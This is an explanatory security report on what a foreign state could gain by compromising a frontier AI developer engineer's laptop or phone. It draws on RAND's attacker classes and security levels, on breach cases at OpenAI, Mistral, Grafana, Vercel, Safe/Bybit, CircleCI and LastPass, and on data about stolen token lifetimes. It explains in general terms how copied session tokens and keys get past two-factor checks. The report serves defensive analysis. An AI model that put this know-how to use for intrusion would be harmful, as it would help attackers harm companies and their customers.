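# What a compromised engineer's device could yield against a frontier AI developer

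## What does an engineer's laptop or phone hold, and what can it reach?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Its engineers and researchers work on laptops and phones, known as endpoints, while the heavy computing runs on servers in data centres. The two main targets for foreign intelligence services are model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and whoever holds them can run the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. The term comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from RAND, a US non-profit research organisation.

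An engineer who flies to a conference with a work laptop or phone takes one of those endpoints out of the building. If a state gets into it, the loss depends less on how the state broke in than on what the device held, what else it could access and how long the intruder stayed.

### Stored and reachable

The stored part of what an attacker wants is on the device's disk and can be read offline. The reachable part is everything on other machines that can be accessed using the device or a key copied from it.

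A researcher's laptop tends to hold an untidy mix of files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list local copies of code, notebooks and documentation, along with email attachments, chat logs and drafts of papers and conference talks. People keep such copies for ordinary reasons, such as working on a plane. But a company may not watch or protect the copies as closely as the originals, and RAND counts them as a separate weakness.

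A phone holds less code than a laptop but more conversation, and some of that conversation is on phones the employer does not own. In September 2026, OpenAI's security team had to ask three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones before it could look at their chats, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs, and its officers found that some of them had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to disappear. OpenAI fired all three, who dispute its account.

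An engineer's device can usually reach far more than it holds, including shared code repositories, chat systems, document stores, cloud systems, and the training clusters (large groups of AI chips) on which the company builds its models. How much of this one ordinary account can reach depends on the employer, and the public evidence is thin and mostly concerns OpenAI. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that anybody there with access to the code could see technical details of many company projects. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that the company kept most of its code in one large repository. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which credits the reporting to Reuters, adds that some research documentation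 was also available through GitHub and Slack. These accounts all go back to the same five unnamed people, so they count as one piece of evidence. OpenAI replied that its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories under strict access controls and that the shared one does not contain the model weights. That reply narrows the claim considerably but does not dispute that a broad shared repository exists.

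An engineer's account can also give access to information well beyond their job. US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to NDTV, a court filing alleges that he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The case involves an alleged insider, and the allegations have not yet been tested in court, but anyone who took over a similar account would have the same search tool.

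An incident in May 2026 shows that a device can give access to material that is not stored on it. Malicious software hit two OpenAI employee devices, and the company then saw unauthorised access in "a limited subset of internal source code repositories" that the two employees could reach, as quoted in The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026). OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that the attackers compromised the company's intellectual property.

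### How a device opens other systems

Each of those systems opens only for a valid credential, so the reachable part depends on which credentials the device carries.

An engineer usually starts the working day with single sign-on. She signs in once, to one company service, which then confirms her identity to the code store, the chat system and the rest. To sign in, she types a password and then supplies a second factor, a separate proof such as a tap on a physical security key or a code from her phone. RAND (2024), in its earlier report on protecting model weights, put single sign-on and multifactor authentication at the lowest of its five security levels, so a frontier developer probably has both.

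After an engineer signs in with her password and second factor, the service issues a session token, which her browser stores and sends with every later request to keep her signed in. The service doesn't ask for the password or second factor again until the token expires, so a thief who copies the token before then may be able to use her account without either.

Engineers also carry keys that have little to do with the browser. SSH (Secure Shell) is a common way of working on a remote computer. An SSH key has a public half, stored on the server, and a matching private half, stored on the laptop. The server admits any machine that can prove it has the private half. A cloud key is a string of characters that gives a person or program similar access to rented data centres. Its holder can read storage, start machines or change settings, within the permissions the company has attached to the key.

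Ordinary session tokens, as well as SSH and cloud keys stored on disk as plain files, are bearer credentials, which means they work for anyone who has a copy. Using that copy from another machine is called replay. Hardware-bound credentials are designed to prevent replay by requiring a private key that a chip in one device does not release.

Credentials stored on a device can give access to systems elsewhere, so what the device holds and what it can reach overlap. Code stored on the device may contain credentials too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat a figure from the earlier RAND report that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits on GitHub (a commit is one saved batch of changes) contain unprotected secrets such as passwords or keys. At that rate, a copied repository with 10,000 commits would include about 55 that contain a secret. This is only an illustration, since a developer that scans its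 own code should do much better, and many old secrets no longer work.

### Three depths of compromise

"A compromised laptop" can mean very different things, and an estimate of its worth says little until it specifies the depth.

The most limited compromise is a one-time copy of the device's contents, with no further access to the machine. If the disk was locked and its encryption holds, the copy may be unreadable. If it is readable, the attacker has everything that was stored on the device when it was copied. The employer can revoke any keys in the copy but cannot take back the documents.

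The compromise is worse if the attacker uses credentials from the device on another machine, because they can then reach files the owner never downloaded and projects she has never opened. This access ends when the token expires, the employer cancels it, or a service blocks a machine it does not recognise.

The most serious compromise is one that lasts while the device's owner keeps working. She passes every security check herself and receives fresh tokens each morning, and the intruder's requests come from the machine her employer expects. The intruder does not have to steal files to learn from her work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an attacker with access to a laptop or phone can use its camera, microphone or screen to observe sensitive work as it happens. The intruder's activity on the servers looks much like a dishonest employee's, and RAND wrote in 2024 that measures against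 insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who get into employees' devices. The intruder has only the owner's permissions unless he finds a way to widen them, and he has to stay hidden the whole time.

RAND categorizes attacks by individual technique rather than by these depths, and it expects a real operation to chain several techniques. An attacker with an hour's access to a laptop could start by copying its data and end by establishing a lasting presence on it.

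### The attackers, in RAND's classes

Who the attacker is matters as much as how deeply they compromise the device. In 2024, RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and the 2026 study reuses those classes unchanged.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
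| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial espionage; also insiders |
| OC4 | About 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading state groups |
| OC5 | About 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

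The classes are thresholds on a continuum, and each includes the abilities of the classes below it. They describe operations rather than countries, so the same intelligence service may run an OC5 operation against one target and an OC4 operation against a hundred others.

OC4 operations are the most relevant class for a travelling engineer. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can mount more than 100 of them a year, so an AI developer need not be a state's first priority to attract one. The budget of $10 million across 100 people comes to only $100,000 each for the year, but an OC4 operation also draws on existing infrastructure, legal cover and the interception of communications. RAND adds that states reuse the tools they build, so one more attack costs them much less than its full price would suggest.

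RAND's feasibility ratings refer to a single operation, but an attacker who tries repeatedly is more likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), twenty independent attempts would have about a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a defender who catches one will look for the next, so the true chance could be well below that.

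### The security levels and the evidence behind them

RAND sets five levels of defence against its five classes of attacker. The 2024 report defined these levels for model weights, and they are now called WSL1 to WSL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5. Each level has the same number as the class of attacker it is meant to stop, so a company at level 4 can likely stop most OC4 operations. RAND is less confident about level 5, saying only that a system could "plausibly" stop most OC5 operations.

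Each level on the insight scale (ISL) includes the measures from the same level on the weight scale (WSL), partly because someone who gets the weights can also work out some of the techniques behind them. It then adds measures of its own. A company may still aim for different levels for the two assets. For example, RAND describes a developer that pursues WSL4 for its weights but settles for ISL2 for its insights because it thinks the weights are more likely to be targeted.

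From WSL2 upwards, the scale for weights requires them to stay on servers and off laptops. The scale for insights has no such rule, and RAND doubts that one could work, because people need the code and documents to do research. RAND writes that some spread across endpoints "appears unavoidable". So a laptop at a well-run company may well hold no weights but a good deal of know-how.

All of this rests on expert judgement. For the 2026 study, RAND consulted 20 specialists, ten in person at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They filled in worksheets rating how feasible each kind of attack was and how well each defence worked. They gave mostly yes-or-no ratings, which RAND combined and converted to a five-point scale. Comparing the two sets of scores showed where a draft level was too weak or too strong. RAND also held eight 45-minute interviews and reviewed published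 cases. The resulting catalogue lists 44 attack vectors, 38 from the 2024 report and six new ones, including reading over someone's shoulder and coaxing secrets out of people in conversation.

That is a reasonable way to gather opinion in a field where victims publish little, but it has weaknesses. Only one of the 20 participants is listed under AI research, compared with eight under security engineering or security leadership. The workshop also took place fourteen months before Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026. The 2024 report had a broader base of 32 interviews, 14 of them with senior staff at frontier AI companies, but its experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, the classes that matter most for a state attacker. Its ratings also assume a victim with only basic defences, so they probably overstate the attacker's chances against a careful developer.

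But many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND for that report said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of publicly known incidents would therefore be too low, perhaps by a lot.

### Why travel matters

RAND listed "physical access to devices in other locations" as a separate attack vector in both 2024 and 2026. If the office is well guarded, an attacker will try to access the device elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that countries often access people's devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection, and that capable attackers have the infrastructure to access devices left in hotel rooms. AI researchers often travel with their laptops to visit conferences, collaborators and customers.

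A device outside the office loses the protection of guards, locked doors and colleagues who might notice a stranger at a desk. The country it is in probably matters more. A foreign intelligence service has to work covertly to get at a laptop in California, but in its own capital it can use the border post, the hotel and the telephone network, and the law may allow it. RAND warned in 2024 that companies based in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home would find their model weights much harder to protect than its analysis implied. An engineer who visits such a country for a week exposes their laptop or phone to the same state power.

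The owner of a stolen laptop will normally report it within hours, but a laptop looks the same after an inspection or an evening in a hotel room as it did before. Its owner may be several time zones from the security team and unsure whether anything happened. A delay in reporting matters little for documents that have already been copied, but it could matter a great deal for credentials, because copied tokens and keys may still work while the incident goes unreported.

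An engineer's device can reach the same systems from a hotel abroad as from her desk, including code repositories, unless her employer has cut that access for the trip.

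## What have attackers obtained from engineers' devices so far?

The best-documented break-ins to engineers' computers happened over the internet, not at airports or in hotels. Most of the victims make software for other companies, and only two, OpenAI and Mistral AI, train large AI models. The cases still matter for a travelling engineer, because a compromised laptop gives an intruder access to the same systems however they got in.

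### OpenAI, May 2026

On 11 May 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into many packages, which are free, ready-made pieces of software that programmers build into their own. Programmers download packages from public registries, chiefly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counts more than 170 affected packages on npm and two on PyPI. The malicious code searched for credentials on the machines it reached. It reached two machines belonging to OpenAI employees through a family of packages called TanStack.

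OpenAI reported on 13 May that attackers took "only limited credential material" from the repositories the two employees could reach. It found that they took no other code or information, and it saw no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials. OpenAI isolated the affected machines and accounts, cancelled user sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code.

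The cleanup from the two infected devices went much further than the theft and made work for everyone who used OpenAI's apps on a Mac. Those repositories also held the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. A signing certificate lets a computer confirm that a program comes from the company named on it, so a thief who had one could try to pass off malicious software as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no such fakes, but it still replaced the certificates for its Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps. It told Mac users to install new versions by 12 June because the old ones might stop working.

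After an earlier incident, OpenAI had sped up its phased rollout of new settings, including one that blocks packages until they have been public for a minimum time. The rollout had not yet reached these two devices. According to OpenAI, the settings would have prevented the download.

OpenAI seems to have contained the attack well, though the only account of it is the company's own. OpenAI hired an outside forensic firm but does not name it or quote its findings. OpenAI also does not say when it detected the attack, but it must have done so within about two days, since the packages appeared on 11 May and its statement on 13 May.

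The malicious code spread automatically and stole credentials wherever it landed; nobody had targeted these two employees. A state that had chosen an engineer for her access would also have wanted to read OpenAI's code and would have tried harder to avoid detection, so the case is only weak evidence of how OpenAI would fare against an OC4 operation.

### Mistral AI and Grafana Labs

The same campaign hit Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models. Tampered versions of Mistral's packages, which customers use to connect their software to its models, appeared on npm and PyPI. GitLab lists the npm versions as available for about three hours, from 22:45 UTC on 11 May to 01:53 the next morning. The npm versions did not work, but the PyPI version collected credentials from the machines of customers who used it. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) attributes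 the incident to the worm and an affected developer device, and reports no impact on the company's "global infrastructure".

A group calling itself TeamPCP then claimed to have much more. According to TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach*, the group offered Mistral's internal repositories for $25,000 and threatened to release them free if nobody bought them within a week. It said they covered training, fine-tuning, the running of finished models, experiments and future projects. If true, that would be a serious loss of algorithmic insights. Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May and does not mention the offer in its advisory. Its statement about infrastructure does not rule out the theft, since someone could copy repositories without affecting the systems that serve customers. The low price could mean that the group exaggerated what it had, or that it wanted to sell quickly and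 the repositories were hard to resell.

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, lost far more code than OpenAI did, through one overlooked key. The malicious code took credentials from build runners, the servers that automatically assemble and test a company's software, rather than from a laptop. But an engineer's laptop can hold the same kind of credentials, and Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) gives an unusually exact timeline of what happened to the stolen ones.

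The credentials leaked at 19:21 UTC on 11 May. Grafana spotted the leak and replaced every credential it believed was affected, but it missed one. Intruders began using it on the morning of 14 May, and about six hours later they started copying repositories, eventually taking all of them. Grafana's security team learned of the theft only because someone published a ransom demand on the evening of 15 May, which Grafana refused to pay. The team found out at 08:30 on 16 May, about 43 hours after the copying began.

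Grafana confirmed the break-in by late afternoon and had suspended or replaced all the credentials it knew to be affected two hours later. Over the following weeks, staff scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering and audited 280 applications connected to the code store. Grafana and Mandiant, the security firm it hired, found no altered production code and no access to customers' systems, but these measures could not recover the copies the attackers had taken.

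### Vercel, through a supplier's employee

In the spring of 2026, an intruder got into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Public accounts don't mention a compromised Vercel device. They trace the intrusion to Context.ai, a small company that offered AI agents to work on people's documents. RH-ISAC's *Vercel Discloses Unauthorized Access to Internal Systems; ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility* describes malware at Context.ai that collected Google credentials and logins to several of the company's technical services. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* credits the finding about a Context.ai employee to Hudson Rock, a cybercrime intelligence firm. Context.ai has not confirmed that a machine was infected, so this first step is less certain than the rest.

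Context.ai and Vercel agree on what happened next. At least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's product with a work account and clicked "Allow All". This created an OAuth token, which lets one online service act inside a person's account at another. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the intruder probably stole such tokens from Context.ai and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, the suite that holds a company's mail and documents. Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into their Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems.

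Those systems held settings that customers store with Vercel, often including passwords and keys for other services. Customers could mark a setting as sensitive, which stopped anyone from reading it back. The intruder read unmarked settings belonging to what Vercel calls a limited subset of customers. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) reports that someone using the ShinyHunters criminal group's name asked $2 million for the stolen data, but Trend Micro marks the alleged sale as unverified.

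Context.ai had found and stopped an intrusion in March, hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike and warned one customer. It learned that tokens had also been stolen only in April, after hearing from Vercel. Trend Micro dates the first use of the stolen token to March, so the intruder probably had several weeks before Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April. Trend Micro also cites a single-source report that OpenAI warned a Vercel customer on 10 April about a leaked key.

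An AI developer therefore can't protect itself by securing only its own laptops. When an employee connects a work account to an outside tool, the tool's staff and anyone who compromises the staff's devices may gain a way into the developer's systems.

### Safe{Wallet} and Bybit, February 2025

The most expensive case also began at a supplier. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in what the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* calls the largest theft of cryptocurrency to date. Several Bybit employees had to approve each large transfer, which they did through a web service run by the supplier, Safe{Wallet}.

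The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe's findings. On 4 February a Safe developer downloaded a project, probably after being tricked into it, and the download gave the attackers control of his laptop. He was one of "very few personnel" with higher access to the company's rented Amazon servers. The attackers took over cloud sessions he had already signed in to, so they did not have to pass two-factor authentication, and they timed their activity to match his working schedule. Between 19 and 21 February they planted malicious code in Safe's website, and Bybit's staff approved a fraudulent transfer that looked routine.

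Safe blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group, while the Safe Ecosystem Foundation used the broader name Lazarus Group. This is the only one of these cases the victims attribute to a state. The attackers wanted money, but an intelligence service seeking research could be just as patient and as careful to look like an ordinary employee at work.

The attackers removed their malware from the Safe engineer's laptop and wiped its record of commands, which left Safe unsure exactly how they had got in. An intruder at an AI developer could do the same. Bybit could at least see what it had lost, because cryptocurrency moves on a public ledger, and its chief executive said soon afterwards that more than 77 per cent of the stolen funds were still traceable. An AI developer has no such ledger for copied source code, so it might not know what had been taken.

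### CircleCI, December 2022

CircleCI runs a service that builds and tests other companies' software, so its customers trust it with keys to their own systems. On 16 December 2022, malware infected one of its engineers' laptops, and the company's antivirus software did not detect it. CircleCI found that the malware had copied a login session that had already passed two-factor authentication, and that the intruder had used it from another machine.

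The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production, the live systems that serve customers, so the intruder could create them too. The intruder looked around on 19 December and took data on 22 December, six days after compromising the laptop. The data included keys and tokens belonging to many customer companies. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the intruder extracted the encryption keys from a running program.

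A customer alerted CircleCI to the break-in by reporting suspicious activity on 29 December, a week after the theft. The company shut off the engineer's account on 4 January. Replacing or cancelling the main groups of exposed tokens took until 7 January, and warnings to the last affected Amazon customers went out by 12 January, three weeks after the theft.

Fewer than five customers told CircleCI that someone had got into their other systems. The true number could be higher. CircleCI said it had no way to know whether the thief had used a customer's secrets elsewhere, so it relied on customers to notice and report it.

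### LastPass, August to December 2022

LastPass sells a password manager, a program that keeps a person's passwords in an encrypted vault. Its losses are the best documented because the UK's data protection authority, the ICO, investigated them. The ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) traces the intrusion from a company laptop to an engineer's home computer and then to the customer backups.

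An intruder who compromised a LastPass software developer's work laptop copied 14 of the company's roughly 200 code repositories, along with technical documentation. The intruder relied on the developer having already signed in, including with a second factor. On 11 August 2022, an alarm went off when the developer's account tried to do something it had no permission to do, and investigators traced the activity to the laptop. LastPass never learned how the laptop was compromised, because the intruder had covered their tracks and a scheduled operating system update coincided with the break-in.

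The stolen code contained some company credentials in plain text, which LastPass replaced. It also contained an encrypted copy of a key to the customer backups. LastPass did not replace that key, reasoning that only four senior engineers had the means to decrypt it, which each kept in their own password vault.

On 12 August, a day after the alarm, an intruder broke into the home computer of one of those four engineers through an out-of-date personal media program. He recorded the engineer's master password and got past the second factor with a stolen token that marked his machine as a trusted device. LastPass let staff link their personal and work vaults, so the master password opened both. The work vault held what he still needed, and between 19 August and 22 September he copied the backup database.

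Karim Toubba, LastPass's chief executive, wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (2023) that the intruder had used information stolen through the laptop to pick targets for the next stage. The code and documents were useful in themselves, but more useful for deciding whose computer to attack next.

New alarms on 15 October went to an email list made up mostly of staff at a former sister company, and people were unsure who should deal with them. LastPass's security team did not hear about them until 2 November, almost six weeks after the copying had ended. On 15 December, Amazon confirmed that the database had been stolen. The database held personal data on 1,631,410 customers in the UK alone, and the ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283, partly for letting senior staff open work vaults from personal devices.

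Customers' passwords were encrypted in the stolen copy. The ICO saw no evidence that anyone had decrypted them, though TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass* notes that researchers have since tied a series of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts to the breach. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder. In March 2023, Toubba reported no ransom demand and no credible sign of a sale, and the ICO could not rule out that more than one group took part.

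### The cases side by side

| Case | Where the attackers got in | What that opened | Time before the victim noticed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Two employee devices | Some code repositories | Not stated; about two days at most | Limited credentials; signing certificates replaced |
| Mistral AI, 2026 | A developer's device | Its packages on public registries | Not stated; npm versions removed in about three hours | Tampered packages reached the public; theft of code claimed but unconfirmed |
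| Grafana Labs, 2026 | Build servers, not a laptop | All code repositories | 43 hours after copying began | All repositories, some business contacts |
| Vercel, 2026 | Reportedly a device at its supplier Context.ai | An employee's Google account, then internal systems | Probably several weeks | Some customers' keys and settings |
| Safe{Wallet} and Bybit, 2025 | A developer's laptop | Cloud servers, then the website | About 17 days | About $1.5 billion |
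| CircleCI, 2022 | An engineer's laptop | Production databases | 13 days after infection | Customers' keys and tokens |
| LastPass, August 2022 | A developer's work laptop | Development systems | Start unknown; an alarm revealed it | 14 repositories, internal documents, credentials |
| LastPass, August to December 2022 | A senior engineer's home computer | Work vault, then cloud backups | 82 days after infection | Customer database and encrypted vaults |

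In all of these accounts, attackers caused the main loss by using the device, or credentials from it, to reach something on a server. This suggests that what a laptop can reach matters more than what it stores. But the victims' evidence is also skewed toward server losses. A company can check its servers' logs to see which repositories somebody copied, but it may have little record of which documents somebody read on a laptop, particularly if the intruder wiped the traces, as happened at Safe and LastPass.

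The size of the loss depended heavily on whose device was compromised. Safe's developer was one of a few people with higher access to the cloud servers, CircleCI's engineer could create production tokens, and LastPass's engineer was one of four people who could unlock the backups. The intruders at OpenAI reached only what two employees could reach, and the loss was small. Giving fewer people privileged access makes a random infection less likely to hit one of them, but it helps less against an attacker who can work out who they are, as the LastPass intruder did.

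Two-factor authentication did not stop the intruders at Safe, CircleCI or LastPass, because the intruders used sessions or tokens that the services already trusted.

Victims were slow to notice, and several learned of the breach from an outsider: Grafana from an extortionist, CircleCI from a customer and Context.ai from Vercel. The LastPass laptop is the clearest example of an alarm working early, because the intruder tried something the developer's account did not allow. An intruder who only read what the engineer was allowed to read would not have set it off. Someone who wanted research and never asked for a ransom, sold a key or moved money would also have given outsiders nothing to report.

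The victims' first conclusions were also often too optimistic. Grafana thought it had replaced every leaked credential, LastPass declared the laptop incident closed, and Context.ai's investigation in March missed the stolen tokens. All three had acted promptly, and Context.ai and LastPass had expert help. These cases are a reason for some caution about OpenAI's statement, which came out two days after the attack began, but they are not evidence that OpenAI was wrong.

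Attackers, by contrast, tend to exaggerate what they stole because they want to sell it. The claims behind the $25,000 offer of Mistral's code and the $2 million offer of Vercel's data have not been publicly confirmed.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

Five of these seven companies' cases ended in a serious confirmed loss, if Bybit's loss counts as part of Safe's case. The cases are not a random sample, so that proportion, about 70 per cent, can't be used to estimate how often a compromised engineer's device leads to serious loss.

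Minor compromises mostly go unreported. The package attack of May 2026 tampered with more than 170 packages, including a collection for the search software OpenSearch that had 1.3 million npm downloads a week by SafeDep's count. Many more companies than the three described here may have had an infected machine. Most of those that removed the infection and found nothing missing had little reason to publish a report, so the published cases make the average compromise look more damaging than it is.

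Quiet state operations are missing for the opposite reason. The victim may never find out, or may tell only its government. RAND's experts described this secrecy, which hides the attacks that matter most here.

These two gaps can badly distort a reader's view of the threat, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose attackers compromise 1,000 engineers' devices in a year. Criminals steal something serious in 60 cases, a state quietly copies what it wants in 40, and nothing much follows in the other 900. Suppose also that the public hears of half of the criminal thefts, 5 per cent of the state ones and 1 per cent of the harmless cases. The public record would then contain 30 criminal thefts, two state operations and nine harmless cases. A reader would conclude that 78 per cent of compromises end in serious loss, when the true share is 10 per cent, and that states are behind 6 per cent of the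 serious losses, when the true share is 40 per cent.

How the disclosed cases distort the overall picture depends on disclosure rates, which nobody knows. The cases can show that an outcome is possible, such as an attacker getting from one laptop to a whole company's customer secrets within six days, but not how often it happens.

The reasons these companies went public make the risk to AI research even harder to estimate. OpenAI needed Mac users to update their apps, and Mistral had to warn people who might have installed a tampered package. CircleCI and Vercel needed customers to change their keys. An extortionist had already publicised Grafana's loss, Bybit's money was visibly missing, and LastPass had lost personal data, which it reported to the regulator. If a state copied an AI developer's training code and research notes from an engineer's account, the developer might have none of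 these reasons to disclose the theft.

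## What do stolen session tokens, SSH keys and cloud keys open, and for how long?

How much a thief gains from a copied credential depends on its type, how long it stays valid and how soon someone revokes it.

### Why a copied session gets past the second factor

A session token is in effect a record that the engineer has already passed the second-factor check. A request carrying it looks much the same from a thief's computer as from hers, unless the service also checks something else, such as the network address or the device.

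Okta, which sells sign-on services to companies, says in a 2026 study of stolen AI accounts that passkeys, which are sign-in keys that resist phishing, make it harder to take over an account with a password but do not stop anyone from using a stolen session token. Changing the password may not help either, because the service no longer requires one during the session, so the company has to end the session itself.

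How easily a company can cancel a token depends on the token's type. Some tokens are random strings that the service looks up in its own records at every request, so deleting the record ends the session at once. Others contain the user's permissions and a digital signature, most often in a format called the JSON Web Token (JWT). Any of the service's computers can verify the signature without consulting a central record, which is fast but means they can't detect that the company has cancelled the token. Services mostly limit this problem by making such tokens expire quickly. Most of the JWTs in Okta's data lasted between a few minutes and an hour.

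The service also issues a refresh token so that people don't have to sign in every hour. This token lasts longer, and the browser exchanges it for new short-lived tokens. Malware on a laptop can copy both kinds, and a one-hour limit protects very little if the thief also holds a refresh token that lasts a month. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) links token lifetime to revocation for this sort of reason. This draft guidance for US federal agencies, from the standards agency NIST, sets a baseline lifetime and allows some flexibility where a service can revoke tokens or detect stolen ones.

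### Six kinds of credential compared

The table below includes repository tokens, which let a program read or change code in a store such as GitHub, and code-signing keys, which are the private keys behind signing certificates. It also includes credentials for coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code on an engineer's behalf. These agents often sign in with an API key, a string that lets a program use a service on somebody's account.

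The table assumes ordinary bearer credentials, with no private key locked inside a chip. Lifetimes depend on the provider and the company's settings, so the entries describe common practice.

| Credential | What it opens | How long it lasts | Does a copy work on another machine? | How the defender cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser session | Whatever the signed-in person can use; with single sign-on, many services at once | Minutes to months | Usually, unless the service checks the device or network | End the user's sessions at the sign-on service and at every service that keeps its own |
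| SSH key | Every server or code store that holds its public half | Indefinitely, unless the company sets an expiry date | Yes, if the private half is an unprotected file | Remove the public half everywhere it appears |
| Cloud key | Storage, machines and settings within its permissions | Hours for temporary keys; until deletion for others | Usually, unless the company restricts network addresses | Disable the key or withdraw its permissions |
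| Repository token | The code its permissions cover, sometimes all of a company's repositories | Minutes to indefinitely | Usually, with the same exception | Cancel it at the code store, whose operator can also cancel stolen tokens in bulk |
| Code-signing key | No system; it makes software look like the company's own | Usually a year or more | Yes, if the key is an unprotected file | Revoke the certificate and release newly signed apps |
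| Coding-agent tokens | The AI account, and any code stores, cloud accounts and chat tools connected to it | Short for access tokens, longer for refresh tokens, often indefinite for API keys | Usually | Sign the agent out, delete its keys and cancel each connection |

Sessions eventually expire, but many keys don't, and people are reluctant to replace them because doing so may break something that depends on them. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, retested leaked credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that more than 64 per cent still worked in January 2026. The credentials came from public code by all kinds of developers, so a frontier AI developer should do much better, but the result shows that a forgotten key can keep working for years.

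SSH keys are also awkward to cancel because the company has to remove the public key that matches the stolen private key, and it may be on hundreds of servers. A company that manages its keys centrally can do this quickly, but if engineers add keys by hand, the company may not know which servers have the key.

Revoking a code-signing certificate can disrupt the company's own customers. After the package attack of May 2026, OpenAI gave Mac users 30 days before it would fully revoke its old certificate, because after that Macs might refuse to open newly downloaded copies of genuine apps signed with it. In the meantime, it worked with platform providers to stop new notarisations. Notarisation is Apple's check on Mac programs, and Macs block a program that lacks it unless the user overrides the protection. OpenAI therefore got much of the benefit of revocation early and could delay the disruption.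 A signing key doesn't give access to files, so a state that wanted research would value it mainly for a later attack.

### How many stolen tokens are still live?

Okta's figures come from stolen data that somebody released for free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. Infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved credentials in bulk, had collected the data from 5,871 computers. Okta searched it for sign-in tokens for AI services and for the large providers that offer those services, then checked how many had not expired by the release date.

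| Provider | Tokens found | Not expired on 2 August 2026 | Share not expired | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% | 245 |
| Cursor (a coding tool) | 32 | 16 | 50% | 26 |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one sign-in for all their services, so their rows include many people who signed in only for email or shopping. Okta's full list has seven narrower services, including Anthropic and Cursor. Those seven services account for 929 tokens, of which 463, about half, had not expired.

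Okta separately counted 555 signed tokens (JWTs) that probably gave access to AI services and 2,937 encrypted tokens, most of them issued by OpenAI. Of all these tokens, 1,843 had not expired. Okta also found 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. That is a small number for 5,871 computers, but an API key may have no expiry date.

An unexpired token may still not work. The user's employer may have spotted the theft and ended the session, or may accept connections only from its own network addresses. Some AI providers also sign users out when they detect abuse. Okta's counts of session tokens are therefore an upper limit on how many would have let a thief in that day.

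The shares still give some indication of how long tokens last. Okta writes that many tokens were valid months after the malware collected them. Since all the tokens came from the same pool of computers, the gap between Google's 94 per cent and Anthropic's 29 per cent probably reflects mostly how long each company lets a session run. An employer can often set a shorter limit for its own staff, so we can't infer from either number what a thief would find on a managed laptop at an AI developer.

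Personal information in a stolen token stays exposed even after the token expires or is revoked. Okta found that 17.7 per cent of all the JWTs in the data, 44,791 in total, included a name, email address or phone number in readable form. These details link a person to a particular service.

### What did attackers take from developers' machines?

Okta's victims were general computer users, and one got the malware from a tampered copy of a strategy game. Two attacks on programmers' tools are closer to an engineer's situation. In August 2025, attackers tampered with Nx, a popular tool for building software. In November 2025, a worm (malicious code that spreads by itself) that researchers call Shai-Hulud 2.0 infected hundreds of npm packages. In both attacks, the malware posted stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories, so security companies could collect and count them.

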